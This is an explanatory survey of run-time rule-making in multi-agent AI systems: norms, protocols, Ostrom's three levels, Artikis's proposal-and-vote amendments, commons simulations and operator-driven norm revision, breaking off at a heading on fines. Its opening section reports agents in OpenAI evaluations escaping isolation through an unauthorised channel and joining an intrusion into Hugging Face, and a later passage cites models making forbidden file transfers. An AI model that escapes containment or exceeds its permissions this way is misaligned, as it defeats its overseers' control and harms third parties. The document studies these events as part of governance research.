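# Setting and revising the rules of multi-agent AI systems while they run

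## What it means to change the rules of a running system

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment while each pursues its own tasks. In the newest kind, language-model agents, a large language model chooses the actions, uses tools and exchanges messages. Agents that share a machine or a market need rules about who may do what and what happens when an agent breaks them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) includes such rules in its definition of a society of agents, so agents that interact often but without common rules do not count as one. Designers usually write the rules at design time, before the system starts. Changing them at run time, while the system operates, is a different task because agents are partway through work they began under the old rules, some of their owners benefit from those rules, and somebody must have the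 authority to replace them.

Suppose that four companies each run an agent that sends computing jobs to a shared processor. Only one agent can use the processor at a time, so a program acting as chair keeps a first-come, first-served queue. No company objects while demand is low. Then demand rises, one company's agent starts sending very long jobs early each morning, and the other three have to wait until noon. Two companies now want short jobs to go first, but the company with the long jobs wants to keep the current rule. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) formally specifies a similar system, with a chair, a single shared resource such as a processor, and agents that can change the rules of access while they use it.

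### Norms, conventions, protocols and constitutions

First come, first served is a norm. A norm is a rule about what agents must, may or must not do. Agents can break it, but they risk a sanction (a penalty or a loss of rights). The chair could break this one by serving a favoured agent early. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage shared pastures and fisheries, used the word more narrowly. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) defines a norm in her sense as a "must" or "must not" with no assigned penalty, which becomes a rule once an "or else" gives somebody the job of punishing violations. Computer scientists who write about multi-agent systems mostly use "norm" for both.

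A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent follows because the others do, with no sanction needed. If the four agents have all come to label a job "short" when it takes under ten minutes, an agent that drew the line at an hour would mostly confuse the others and gain little. Designers can easily miss conventions because nobody writes them down. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with a case from July 2026. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorised channel, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and developed their own conventions and division of labour. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

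A protocol specifies which messages or actions agents may exchange, in what form and order, and what they mean. To use the shared processor, an agent sends a request, the chair assigns it the processor for a fixed time, and the agent releases the processor when finished. Replacing the queue with a rule that short jobs go first changes a norm. It may also require a change to the protocol, because the chair cannot favour short jobs unless requests include how long each job will take.

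A constitution for a system of agents is a written set of natural-language rules given to all of them. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses a slightly narrower definition, in which every rule has a short name, guidance in plain words and an explicit priority, and agents follow the highest-priority rule when several apply. This differs from Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic in which a single model criticises and revises its own outputs against written principles. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) explains that Anthropic's method shapes one model's dispositions at training time, whereas run-time rules bind a mixed society of agents and determine what they may do, whatever their inclinations.

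### Ability, permission and power

Artikis distinguishes between physical capability, permission and institutional power, which everyday speech conflates. Physical capability is what an agent is able to do, and permission is what the norms allow it to do. Institutional power is the standing, granted by the rules, to create an official fact by performing an act. For example, a chair can carry a motion by declaring it carried, but the motion does not carry if someone else says the same words.

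In Artikis's specification, every agent can physically send any message at any time. The chair has the power to assign the resource when it is free and the recipient is the best candidate, which under a first-come, first-served rule is the agent with the earliest request. But the chair does not have permission to assign the resource to an agent that has had the last three turns. If it grants that agent a fourth turn in a row, the assignment stands and the agent holds the resource, but the chair incurs a sanction. Conversely, an agent that already has a request waiting has permission to send another but no power to give it any effect, so the chair ignores the message and nobody incurs a sanction.

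Read literally, these two conditions can also jam the system. If the earliest request comes from an agent that has just had three turns, the chair has the power to serve only that agent, but the norms forbid it, so the chair can't give the processor to anyone without a breach. A designer could easily overlook this case when writing the rules and discover it soon after the system gets busy.

The distinction matters just as much for changing a rule. Any of the four agents can broadcast the message "from now on, short jobs go first", but the message officially changes the rule only if the existing rules give that agent, in that role, the power to change it.

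### Why designers cannot count on compliance

None of the four companies can read the others' code. Artikis calls a system open when parties with competing interests build the agents and nobody has access to an agent's internal state. Agents in such a system may break the rules by accident or on purpose, and the designer has to plan for both. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, add that open systems have no central controller or common goal, and that decisions in them come too fast and too often for a human operator to step in each time. Building agents with language models does not make them easier to inspect. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, call a language model a black box whose knowledge is stored in the weights of a network, whereas developers of older rule-based systems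 could trace the reasoning step by step.

An owner can have reason to break a rule even when every owner would prefer that all of them kept it. This is a social dilemma: each agent gains by not cooperating, though all are better off if all cooperate. Pitt and colleagues model it with a standard game. Suppose the four companies pool computing time from their own machines. Agent *i* has one unit, contributes a share *r<sub>i</sub>* of it and keeps the rest, and receives

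*u<sub>i</sub>* = (α/*n*) × (sum of all contributions) + β(1 − *r<sub>i</sub>*), where α > β and α/*n* < β.

Here *n* is the number of agents, α is the weight of pooled time and β is the weight of time kept back. Take *n* = 4, α = 2 and β = 1. If all four agents contribute their whole unit of time, each receives 2. If one keeps its unit while the other three contribute theirs, it receives 2.5 and they receive 1.5 each. If all four follow this incentive and keep their units, each receives 1.

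Sanctions are the usual remedy, but Törnberg doubts that they would work unchanged on AI agents. Owners can copy or replace an agent, or run it under changing identities, so penalising the agent may affect no one. Törnberg would therefore hold identifiable people or organisations accountable, supported by records of what their agents did.

Rules go out of date even when every agent follows them. A first-come, first-served rule that suits a quiet processor may not suit a busy one. In Artikis's examples, agents may lower the limit on consecutive turns as their number grows, or give priority to agents with a clean record as breaches multiply. Agents may also need to revise the rules when a large share of the sensors in a network fail, or when voters learn to manipulate the voting procedure. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) extends the point to language models. It argues, but does not measure,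 that static safety rules and periodic audits presuppose stability and clear accountability, which changing groups of models lack. Revision also has a drawback, because owners plan around rules that they expect to last.

### Ostrom's three levels

Ostrom's framework sorts rules into three levels. The first would include a rule that short jobs go first, the second would cover who decides on that rule, and the third would cover who determines who decides. The definitions below follow Polski and Ostrom's *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design*.

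| Level | What its rules settle | On the shared processor |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Day-to-day choices | The earliest request goes first; no agent gets a fourth turn in a row |
| Collective-choice | Who may take part in changing operational rules, and how | Each company has one vote, and a new queueing rule needs a simple majority |
| Constitutional | Who may take part in making collective-choice rules, and how these may change | Only the four founding companies, acting unanimously, can alter the voting rule |

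Polski and Ostrom illustrate the levels with American banks. For a long time, these banks could study the case for opening branches across state lines and lobby for it, but only legislatures could decide to allow it. Similarly, the agent of the company that wants short jobs first can argue for the change, but it must queue in the meantime.

Lower-level rules are easier to change, as Pitt and colleagues note in their account of Ostrom. While people revise them, the level above looks fixed, so everyone can plan around it. With several levels, people who lose at one may also be tempted to take the dispute to another, which McGinnis calls a level-shifting strategy. For example, a company that keeps losing votes about the queue may start campaigning to change who can vote.

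A text given to all agents as their constitution may contain only operational rules, such as how to order jobs, and leave open who can amend it, so having one does not mean that the system has a constitutional level. In *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019) argue that a system without a constitutional level will either not change or will drift informally, to the advantage of its most powerful members. Their main example is cryptocurrency. Bitcoin's limit on the size of a block of transactions kept fees high, which benefited the miners who process transactions, but it made buyers and sellers wait, and the software contained no procedure for settling the dispute. In 2016 a hacker diverted millions of dollars from a project on Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. After weeks of debate, the foundation behind Ethereum improvised a kind of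 vote among coin holders on whether to reverse the theft. Both cases involve human communities, and they show how the lack of a procedure causes harm but do not prove that a formal one would have done better.

### How a rule reaches a language-model agent

If the companies do settle on short jobs first, the new rule still has to reach the agents. The simplest way is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. Bădică and colleagues point out that a fact supplied this way serves the current session and does not change the model, so somebody has to supply it again next time. An agent can also ignore the rule, however sternly it is worded. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents that deliberated on rules for a public-good game produced a minimum contribution with "automatic" enforcement, but nothing in the simulation enforced it. The agents read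 the rule and decided whether to comply. Fines change the incentives but leave the choice with the agent. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares a written prohibition alone with a monitored regime of fines and notices, and even under the monitored regime the institution does not rewrite what an agent proposes.

A rule can also be built into an agent's tools. If the tool for submitting jobs accepts one job at a time, the agent cannot use it to flood the queue, and there is no instruction to disobey. The agent can still look for a way around the limit, as the agents in OpenAI's evaluations did when they found a channel that nobody had meant to give them.

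The strictest method lets agents propose any act but uses code outside the model to check each one and block those that are forbidden. Researchers who study norms call this regimentation, and it predates language models. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes AMELI, a system that enforced an institution's specification regardless of what went on inside the agents.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, compared written rules in prompts with code that blocks forbidden actions. A model planned a task that involved a restricted file. A specialist inside its own organisation could do the work, but an outside specialist offered a higher payoff. The file could go outside only after approval or an authorised clean-up. With no rule, the forbidden transfer happened in 46 of 384 episodes. A detailed written rule in the prompt and a code guard that checked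 where the file came from each reduced that to 0. Under the written rule, the models never attempted the transfer. Under the guard, they attempted it in 51 episodes, and in 44 of those they finished the task properly after being blocked. A weaker guard, which checked only the file's current label, let 22 violations through, all in scenarios where an ordinary transformation, such as relabelling, could make the label permissive. Blocking code is therefore only as reliable as the record it checks, and anyone who changes a rule has to change that record too.

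The result should not settle the choice between prompts and code. Only one model made decisions in each episode, over at most six steps, and the prompt and the weaker guard also gave the model different information. The true rate could be nearly 1 per cent despite the count of 0 in 384. The main comparison used models such as GPT-4.1 Mini, which were much weaker than the strongest available by then.

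A second experiment by Abdullah X is closer to the shared processor. Four agents each made one request from a pool of 100 units of computing capacity, and code capped every request at 30. Some agents could see the cap and others could not. Among agents that needed less than 30 and served their own interest, requests for exactly 30 rose from 0 of 256 with the cap hidden to 7 of 256 with it visible. Among agents told to maximise the welfare of all, they rose from 2 to 16. Adding a sentence that asked agents to request only what they needed brought both counts to 0. The effect of showing the cap is small, but it occurred with the same code, when only the agents' knowledge of the cap differed.

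On the shared processor, each company writes its own agent's prompt, and whoever runs the processor controls the guard. All four companies must cooperate each time they change a rule that exists only in prompts. The processor's operator can change a rule in the guard without anyone else's agreement, and the others may first learn of it when a job fails.

### Who decides, and who is bound

- The agents can decide together, for instance by a vote, and the result binds every member, including those who voted against it.
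- An operator who watches the processor can impose a new rule alone, and it binds every agent that uses the processor.
- Two or more agents can bargain, say by trading a morning slot for an afternoon one, and their agreement binds only those who made it.
- Habit can drift until short jobs in practice go first, in which case nobody has decided anything and each agent is held only by what it expects the others to do.
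- The developers who maintain a shared protocol can publish a new version, and it binds every system that adopts it, including many whose owners had no part in the decision.

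## How agents can amend a protocol by proposal and vote

Before the four companies' agents can settle the queueing dispute by a vote, someone has to decide which rules they may reopen, who can propose a change, and when a successful proposal takes effect. Artikis worked out answers in formal logic for agents sharing a resource under a chair. The design dates from 2010, so its agents exchange a few standard messages and don't draft or debate rules in ordinary language.

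### Which rules the agents can change

Artikis separates core rules, which always apply, from "degrees of freedom", the parts of a protocol that agents can change while the system runs. The example has three changeable parts:

- who goes next: the agent with the earliest request, an agent picked at random, an agent that asked to run a particular type of job, or an agent with no sanctions
- how many turns in a row the chair may give one agent: three, six or nine
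- what an agent may do with its turn: run any type of job, or only the type it named in its request

Choosing one option for each part gives a complete set of rules, which Artikis calls a specification point. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 specification points, and an amendment moves the system from one point to another. The four companies' current rules are the point (earliest request, three turns, any type).

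The designer writes the rules for every option in advance, and a move switches some of them on and others off. Agents can therefore choose only among these options. If the designer never thought of auctioning turns, no majority can introduce an auction. But the designer can check everything the agents could choose before the system starts. In this way, Artikis rules out combining priority for agents that name a certain type of job with permission to run any type once they have the processor. Under that combination, an agent could ask to run a short job, jump the queue and run a long one. Three of the 24 points contain it, so 21 remain.

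Artikis arranges the procedures in levels so that the voting rules can change too. Level 0 is the sharing of the processor, level 1 is a vote on the rules of level 0, and level 2 is a vote on the rules of level 1. Artikis calls these amendment procedures "meta protocols". In the example, the only part of level 1 that can change is the majority needed to pass a motion, and nothing about level 2 can change at run time. A designer can add more levels, but the top one stays fixed. Pitt and colleagues match these levels to Ostrom's three, although they define no constitutional rules in their own model.

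### From a proposal to a new rule

An amendment goes through up to five steps:

1. An agent proposes a new specification point for level 0 or level 1.
2. Another agent seconds the proposal. If nobody does, it lapses.
3. Any agent may object. If the proposal has a seconder and nobody objects, it takes effect at once.
4. If somebody objects, the proposer and the objector argue the case.
5. The agents vote, and the chair counts the votes and declares the result.

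Every agent except the chair has the power to propose new rules, provided that the new rules differ from the present ones and avoid the excluded combination, and that no vote on the same level's rules is already under way. The ban on simultaneous votes keeps the procedure orderly, but it also lets agents obstruct changes. Two agents could take turns proposing and seconding changes to the queue that they know others will oppose, and nobody could propose a different change to the rules of level 0 while each vote ran. Artikis mentions that an extra condition could cap the number of changes one agent can propose.

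The third step saves time on changes that everybody accepts, but it also makes silence count as consent. On the shared processor, two companies' agents could change the queue overnight if the other two failed to object in time. Artikis leaves deadlines out of the formulas for simplicity, so anyone who builds such a system has to decide how long agents have to respond.

When a proposal goes to a vote, the chair of the processor presides, and every other agent can vote unless it has a sanction on its record for a breach at any level. Artikis leaves open whether a sanction removes the vote permanently or only for a time. If the loss is permanent, the electorate shrinks each time another voter is sanctioned, and the remaining voters make rules for everyone. A designer could use different criteria, such as excluding agents that joined recently.

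The rule changes only when the chair uses its institutional power to declare the motion carried. This makes the chair a weak point, especially if one of the four companies runs it. Pitt and colleagues oblige the chair to declare the result that follows from the votes, but an agent can break an obligation. A false declaration might still change the rule, depending on how the designer defines the power to declare, which neither paper specifies. The safer design gives the chair the power to declare only the true result, which requires software that can count the votes independently.

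### Limits on what agents may propose

Artikis adds two limits to discourage drastic or harmful changes. The first is a maximum distance between the present rules and the proposed ones. To measure it, the designer gives each option a rank, takes the difference in rank for each changeable part and combines the differences. With a weighted Manhattan distance, the kind used in Artikis's own tests, the distance between two points *a* and *b* is

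*d*(*a*, *b*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>|*a*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>| + *w*<sub>2</sub>|*a*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>| + *w*<sub>3</sub>|*a*<sub>3</sub> − *b*<sub>3</sub>|

Here *a*<sub>1</sub> is the rank of the first part in point *a*, and *w*<sub>1</sub> is the weight the designer gives that part. The ranks and weights below are invented for illustration.

| Changeable part | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Weight |
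|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes next | Earliest request | No sanctions | Named job type | Random | 2 |
| Turns in a row | Three | Six | Nine | – | 1 |
| Use of a turn | Any type | Named type only | – | – | 1 |

Suppose an agent wants to move from (earliest request, three turns, any type) to (named job type, six turns, named type only). The distance is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 6. If the maximum is 4, the agent may not propose this change. But it may first propose (earliest request, six turns, named type only), at a distance of 2, and then propose changing who goes next, at a distance of 4. The limit slows the change and gives opponents a second chance to stop it.

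The ranks are a matter of judgement. If the designer swapped the ranks of "no sanctions" and "named job type", the original proposal would have a distance of 2 × 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the agent could make it in one step. Whoever sets the ranks and weights therefore has some influence over every later amendment.

The second limit concerns expected utility, an estimate of how well the whole system would work under the new rules. One possible measure is the average time agents wait for the processor. An agent may propose a change if the estimate reaches a set minimum or is higher than the estimate for the present rules. A better average can still leave some agents worse off. Serving short jobs first, for example, usually lowers the average wait, but the company with long jobs would wait longer. Somebody also has to update the estimates as conditions change.

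If the current rules fall below the minimum, agents become obliged to propose something better. Read literally, Artikis's formula obliges every agent to propose every alternative it is permitted to propose. A practical version would need a rule for which agent should act first.

Both limits restrict agents' permission to propose a change, but not their power to do so. An agent that exceeds either limit is sanctioned, but its proposal still counts and the others can pass it. By contrast, no agent has the power to propose the excluded combination of job priority and free use. A designer could make the distance or utility limit absolute in the same way, but if the limit were too tight, the agents could be stuck with rules that no longer suit anyone. Even when the limits restrict only permission, tight thresholds can leave agents with no permitted move from most points, and Artikis recommends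 checking for this in advance.

### Changing the voting rule first

Artikis illustrates the design with a run that has a chair and six other agents. At the start, the earliest request goes first, and votes at both levels require a 75 per cent majority. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 request the processor, in that order. Agents 3 and 5 are at the back of the queue and want the chair to pick at random from the waiting agents, which would give them a chance of an earlier turn. Before proposing this, they try to lower the majority it will require.

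Agent 3 proposes that a simple majority should be enough at level 1. Agent 5 seconds the proposal and agent 1 objects, so the agents vote at level 2. Five vote in favour and agent 1 votes against. That is 83 per cent, so the chair declares the motion carried.

Agent 5 then proposes random selection, and agent 3 seconds it. Agent 5 has the power to make this proposal but lacks permission, because the expected utility of random selection is below both the minimum and the estimate for the present rule. The proposal goes ahead, but agent 5 is sanctioned and loses its vote. Agent 2 objects. Agents 3, 4 and 6 vote in favour, and agents 1 and 2 vote against. The 60 per cent in favour is enough for a simple majority but would have failed under the old rule. The chair then gives the processor to agent 3.

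The sanction did not affect the outcome. With agent 5 voting, the result would have been 4 to 2, or 67 per cent, which still passes under a simple majority and fails under a 75 per cent rule. The sanction could have decided a closer vote. If agent 4 had opposed the change, it would have lost 3 to 2 instead of tying 3 to 3. Only agent 5 was penalised, although agent 3 had seconded the proposal and got the next turn. Artikis notes that a designer can extend the limits to seconding, which would make it harder for allies to let one member take the sanction for all of them.

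Agent 2 voted to lower the threshold, then opposed random selection, which the lower threshold made possible. If it had voted against the first motion, only four of the six agents would have been in favour, so the 75 per cent rule would have stayed in place and random selection would have failed.

A high threshold at level 1 therefore protects a minority only if the threshold at level 2 is at least as high. Artikis allows a system in which level 1 needs two-thirds and level 2 needs a simple majority. With 100 voters, 51 agents could lower the level 1 threshold to a simple majority and then pass whatever they wanted, so the two-thirds rule would only delay them. If the four companies require unanimity to change their voting rule, the company with long jobs can block this tactic, but any company can also block a sensible change to the rule.

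### What the formal checks proved

Artikis wrote the rules in C+, a language for describing states and the actions that lead from one to another. The Causal Calculator program translates this description into propositional logic and searches for every state that satisfies a given query. The search covers all the model's states under the chosen settings, whereas a few test runs might miss some.

One check confirmed that, under a rule set that lets agents run only the type of job they named, no state gives an agent permission to run another type. A second check confirmed that no agent is ever both obliged to propose a change and forbidden to do so. This was almost guaranteed, since the definition of the obligation already requires permission. The third check was more informative. It showed that whenever a chair uses its power to declare a motion carried, the rules one level down change. In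 some of these cases the new rules fell below the minimum utility, so the agents were immediately obliged to propose another change.

The proofs show that the procedure works as designed, but not that agents would use it well. Artikis wrote the proposals and votes in the six-agent run by hand, and there is no experiment in which self-interested agents decide when to propose, whom to support or whether to accept a sanction. The paper also does not address when a system's rules need changing, and the thresholds for distance and utility in its tests were arbitrary.

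The Causal Calculator can also become slow when the system has many possible states. Artikis had used another logic, the Event Calculus, which tracks powers and permissions efficiently as events arrive, but that implementation could not prove properties of the rules in advance.

### Ostrom's principles in a simulated commons

For evidence about how a system performs when its members can change a rule, the main source is a simulation by Pitt and colleagues. Ostrom had identified eight principles shared by human communities that managed a common resource for a long time. Pitt and colleagues expressed six of them as rules in the Event Calculus:

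- Boundaries: it is clear who may use the resource.
- Fit: the rules for sharing suit local conditions.
- Participation: those affected by the rules take part in choosing and changing them.
- Monitoring: the monitors are users of the resource or answer to them.
- Graduated sanctions: penalties increase with repeated breaches.
- Dispute resolution: members can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply.

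The seventh principle is that outside authorities do not override the community. It held automatically because the simulation had no outside authority that could do so. The eighth, which concerns small institutions nested within larger ones, was left for future work.

Each simulated institution began with 100 members, 20 outsiders and a pool that held at most 10,000 units. When a member could join a queue, it asked for an average of 50 units in nine steps out of ten, so total demand was about 4,500 units per step. The supply changed every 50 steps, and in lean periods no more than 3,500 units arrived per step. An institution ran for 500 steps unless it failed first, by emptying the pool or losing all its members. Pitt and colleagues ran 100 trials with each combination of principles.

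Members could vote on one rule, the method for sharing the pool. They chose between a queue, which gave agents at the front what they asked for, and rationing, which gave each agent at most an equal share. A member typically voted for the queue when the pool was more than three-quarters full and for rationing otherwise. The method with the most votes won. When participation was switched off, an external party chose the method.

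The table shows the results of the first two sets of trials. In both, half the outsiders took from the pool without permission. In the second set, half the members could also take up to 20 per cent more than their allocation, and some members took the wrong amount by accident. The last column gives the total agents took from the pool, out of a theoretical maximum of 2,002 thousand units.

| Members | Principles in force | Fate of the institutions | Units taken (thousands) |
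|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | Boundaries | All failed around step 140 | 597 |
| All comply | Boundaries, fit | About a fifth lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
| All comply | Boundaries, fit, participation | All survived | 1,993 |
| Half cheat, with accidents | Boundaries, fit, participation | Four-fifths failed before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765 |
| Half cheat, with accidents | The same, plus monitoring | Very few failed, but most members were gone | 1,000 |
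| Half cheat, with accidents | The same, plus graduated sanctions | None failed | 1,537 |
| Half cheat, with accidents | The same, plus appeals | Very few failed, and more members stayed | 1,581 |

Adding participation to an honest institution had a large effect, but the comparison does not isolate the value of voting. Members chose a method at every step, while the external party used the same process only once every 50 steps and so could not react when the supply fell. Pitt and colleagues attribute the difference to this slow response. An external party that decided at every step might have done just as well. The result supports revising the rules frequently, whether the members or an external party revise them.

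The trials with cheating members support lenient enforcement. With monitoring alone, the institution expelled a member for its first reported offence. This saved the pool but drove out far more than 50 of the 100 members, including many who had made honest mistakes. Under graduated sanctions, a member lost access for 5 steps after a first offence, 10 after a second and 15 after a third, and faced expulsion only after that. Members who returned could choose to comply in future. Appeals succeeded if the member had no reports against it in the previous 30 steps. This leniency kept more members, but it also let some deliberate cheats off, and a few institutions emptied their pools early as a result.

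Monitoring could ruin an institution. Each inspection used 50 units from the pool, so inspecting 10 per cent of 100 members used 500 units per step. When all members complied, this rate of inspection destroyed every institution before step 150, although all survived without monitoring. Inspecting only 1 per cent of members caused very few failures. When half of the members cheated deliberately, more inspection helped institutions survive. Without monitoring, every institution failed before step 160. With 1 per cent inspected, almost 95 per cent failed before step 175 and the rest before step 410. With 10 per cent inspected, 30 per cent failed before step 175 and the rest survived. The best inspection rate depended on how honest the members were, which the institution could not learn. Its members also could not vote on the rate, because the experimenters fixed it before each run.

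Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Institutions whose members complied did not need to monitor them, and monitoring could make those institutions fail. A few institutions failed even with all six principles in force. The simulation also made running an institution unusually easy, because an agent always filled each official role, the monitor reported accurately, and voting used no resources. A full run with 100 members voting at every step would involve 50,000 ballots. Pitt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the resources needed to change rules.

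The voters were also simple. They followed a fixed formula, and unlike agents 3 and 5 in Artikis's example, none of them tried to change the voting rule first. Lewis and Ekárt point out in *Social and Asocial Learning in Collective Action Problems* that agents in open systems often learn behaviours that serve their own goals. A learning agent might vote for whichever method gave it the most units, even as the pool ran down.

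Pitt and colleagues gave their agents ready-made institutions, which leaves open whether agents would set them up themselves. In the simulation in *Managing the commons* (2016), users of a common resource changed their behaviour through an evolutionary process and eventually established their own management institution. Both the users and the resource benefited. The model is highly abstract, so it offers only some reason to think that agents could build such institutions without an outside designer.

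### Fewer debates, more standing rules

Voting on every decision may take more time than the agents have. In *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations*, Scott, Mertzani and colleagues (2024) propose that agents agree on rules in advance and let a computer apply them, which they call a social contract. They test this in a game where groups of agents ride bicycles built for several riders. The riders pedal towards boxes of energy, share out what they find and try to escape a threat that can eliminate them. Pedalling uses energy, so each rider is tempted to let the others do the work.

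The riders could debate every choice of target, every division of energy and every request to join. If a game has *i* iterations of *j* rounds each, with *k* decisions per round, that takes up to *i* × *j* × *k* debates. With a contract, the riders negotiate once at the start of each iteration, for a total of *i* negotiations. The simulation has 100 iterations of 100 rounds, so if each round had four decisions, debating everything would take 40,000 debates, compared with 100 contract negotiations. These totals don't account for length. Negotiating a complete contract could take much longer than choosing one box, and the contract could leave out a situation that the riders later face.

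Scott and colleagues write the rules of a contract as inequalities. For example, the riders might agree to consider a box only if its distance *d* is at most 100 units and its payoff *p* is at least 1.5 times its distance:

*d* − 100 ≤ 0

1.5*d* − *p* ≤ 0

A box at a distance of 60 with a payoff of 95 passes both tests. With a payoff of 80, it would fail the second, since 1.5 × 60 is 90. The computer stores the coefficients in a matrix and removes every box that fails. If only one box remains, the riders have nothing left to debate. They can amend a rule by changing a number, unless the rule is marked as fixed. A central server applies the contract, so a rider cannot misapply a rule for its own benefit, but the riders depend on whoever controls the server.

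One experiment tested the speed of this method with up to 1,000 rules and 32 agents. The program ran about five times faster when the rules were sorted by the type of decision they govern, because it then checked only the relevant ones. This is roughly the expected gain, since there were five types of decision.

A second experiment, with 100 agents and 30 repetitions, compared a rule that agents could change with one that they could not. At first, riders could consider only boxes within 1,000 units. Agents with less than half of their maximum energy proposed widening this radius by 5 per cent, and those with more proposed narrowing it by the same percentage. With no boxes, agents survived for about 20 rounds under either version. With 2.5 boxes per agent, they survived for about 80 rounds when they could change the radius and about 40 when they could not. The riders had used up the nearby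 boxes, and the fixed rule stopped them from going after those further away. This shows that an outdated rule can shorten agents' survival. Scott and colleagues did not test a fixed rule with a larger radius, which might have removed much of the difference. All the agents also followed the same formula for proposing changes, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents whose interests conflict.

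Neither experiment compared contracts with deliberation. Scott and colleagues planned a third that would do so by counting how many riders left or were forced off their bicycles under each system. They expected contracts to cause at most about 10 per cent more departures. Their conclusion nevertheless refers to simulation results showing that contracts perform better than deliberation. The experiments support only the narrower claim that contracts need fewer rounds of negotiation and that a computer can apply them quickly. They did not test whether contracts lead to the decisions that the agents would have reached by debate.

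Another way to avoid the effort of collective decisions is to leave the rules to one person. In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, Frey and Sumner (2018) studied 5,216 amateur Minecraft servers. By default, the administrator who founds a server decides all of its rules alone and bears the costs of running it. Frey and Sumner measured success by the number of players who returned at least once a week for four consecutive weeks. Large, successful communities had more rules, covering a wider range of problems, and relied more on rules that concentrated power in the administrator.

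These communities consist of people, and the study did not compare them with servers where players vote on the rules, so it cannot show that administrators govern better than assemblies. Players who dislike an administrator's decisions can also move to another server. Frey and colleagues examined whether this competition makes administrators respond to their members and found that its effectiveness varied across cases. The company with long jobs may have nowhere else to run them, in which case the threat of leaving would give it little protection against an operator who sets the rules alone.

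## How an operator can revise norms by watching the system

An operator can change the rules without giving the agents a say, using their behaviour as evidence. Suppose the four companies let an operator run the shared processor, and the operator wants the average wait to stay below 20 minutes. Software records who follows or breaks each rule and how long each job waits. When waits grow too long, the software estimates which rules are making them longer, changes a rule or the fine for breaking it, and goes back to recording.

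Researchers have mostly tested this loop on simulated traffic, where the operator is something like a city council and the agents are cars that make simple, consistent choices. The results therefore show how quickly software can find good rules for predictable agents. They are much weaker evidence about language-model agents, because an owner can change an agent's behavior overnight by rewriting its prompt.

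### Relaxing, strengthening and replacing a rule

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, divide a norm into four parts: the condition under which it applies, the behaviour it requires or forbids, the deadline after which it lapses, and the sanction. They compare an old set of norms *N* with a new set *N*′ by asking which possible histories of the system would break each. If Viol(*N*) stands for the histories in which somebody breaks a norm in *N*, then the revision is

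- a relaxation if Viol(*N*′) is a proper subset of Viol(*N*), so that agents may do everything they could do before and more
- a strengthening if Viol(*N*) is a proper subset of Viol(*N*′)
- an alteration in every other case.

On the shared processor, raising the limit from three turns in a row to six is a relaxation, because a chair that breaks the new limit would also have broken the old one. Putting short jobs first is an alteration, because the old and new queueing rules each forbid some orders of service that the other requires.

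One of their scenarios concerns a road 10 kilometres long. The operator wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it, but the current norm forbids driving above 15 km/h, with a fine of €10,000. A car that obeys needs at least 40 minutes, so obedience guarantees failure. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest three relaxations, and simple arithmetic shows how far each one helps:

- If the limit rises to 20 km/h, a car can finish in 30 minutes.
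- If the limit applies only in heavy traffic, cars can meet the target in light traffic, but in heavy traffic they still need 40 minutes.
- If the limit ends halfway, the first half takes at least 20 minutes, and the car has to average at least 20 km/h over the rest.

The operator could also leave the limit alone and cut the fine to €5. The same driving would still break the norm, so this is not a relaxation. The lower fine works only if drivers respond by breaking the limit. A driver who always obeys rules would still take 40 minutes, and a driver who broke the limit would pay a fine for helping the operator reach the target. If the operator knows that breaches are useful, changing the limit is better.

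Strengthening a norm suits the opposite problem. In another scenario, the operator wants to reduce noise near a road, but drivers often exceed the 50 km/h limit because the fine is only €5. The operator can raise the fine to €10,000, or extend the limit to the surrounding streets so that drivers do not accelerate as soon as they leave the road. An alteration might reverse the right of way on a narrow road when the queue at one end grows too long. Dell'Anna and colleagues warn that the effects of alterations are hard to predict, which is a difficulty for the four companies because their dispute is about an alteration.

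### Estimating whether a rule helps

In the road scenario, arithmetic was enough to show that the norm did harm. Usually the operator has to find out from data. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, use a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. The network connects the conditions in the system, whether agents obey each norm, and whether the system meets its objectives. For each set of conditions, the software can then compare two probabilities:

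*P*(objectives met | norm obeyed) and *P*(objectives met | norm broken).

The software tries to reduce breaches of a norm if the system meets its target more often when the norm is obeyed, and to allow more breaches if the system does better when the norm is broken. Suppose that on busy mornings the processor meets its waiting target in 40 per cent of the hours when the chair respects the three-turn limit, and in 70 per cent of the hours when it doesn't. The limit then appears to do harm in the mornings, even if it helps in the afternoons.

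The operator can also compare whether agents obey the norms with whether the system meets its target. If agents break the norms and the system misses its target, the operator should look at enforcement first. If agents obey the norms and the system still misses its target, either the norms are wrong or the cause is something that no norm covers.

These comparisons show only correlation. The chair may break the three-turn limit mainly on mornings when only one company has much work, and waits would be short on those mornings anyway. The operator can correct for this by adding the number of waiting agents to the conditions, but must first recognize that it matters. Switching the limit on and off at randomly chosen hours would give stronger evidence, though it would cause the companies some confusion.

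### Changing the fine

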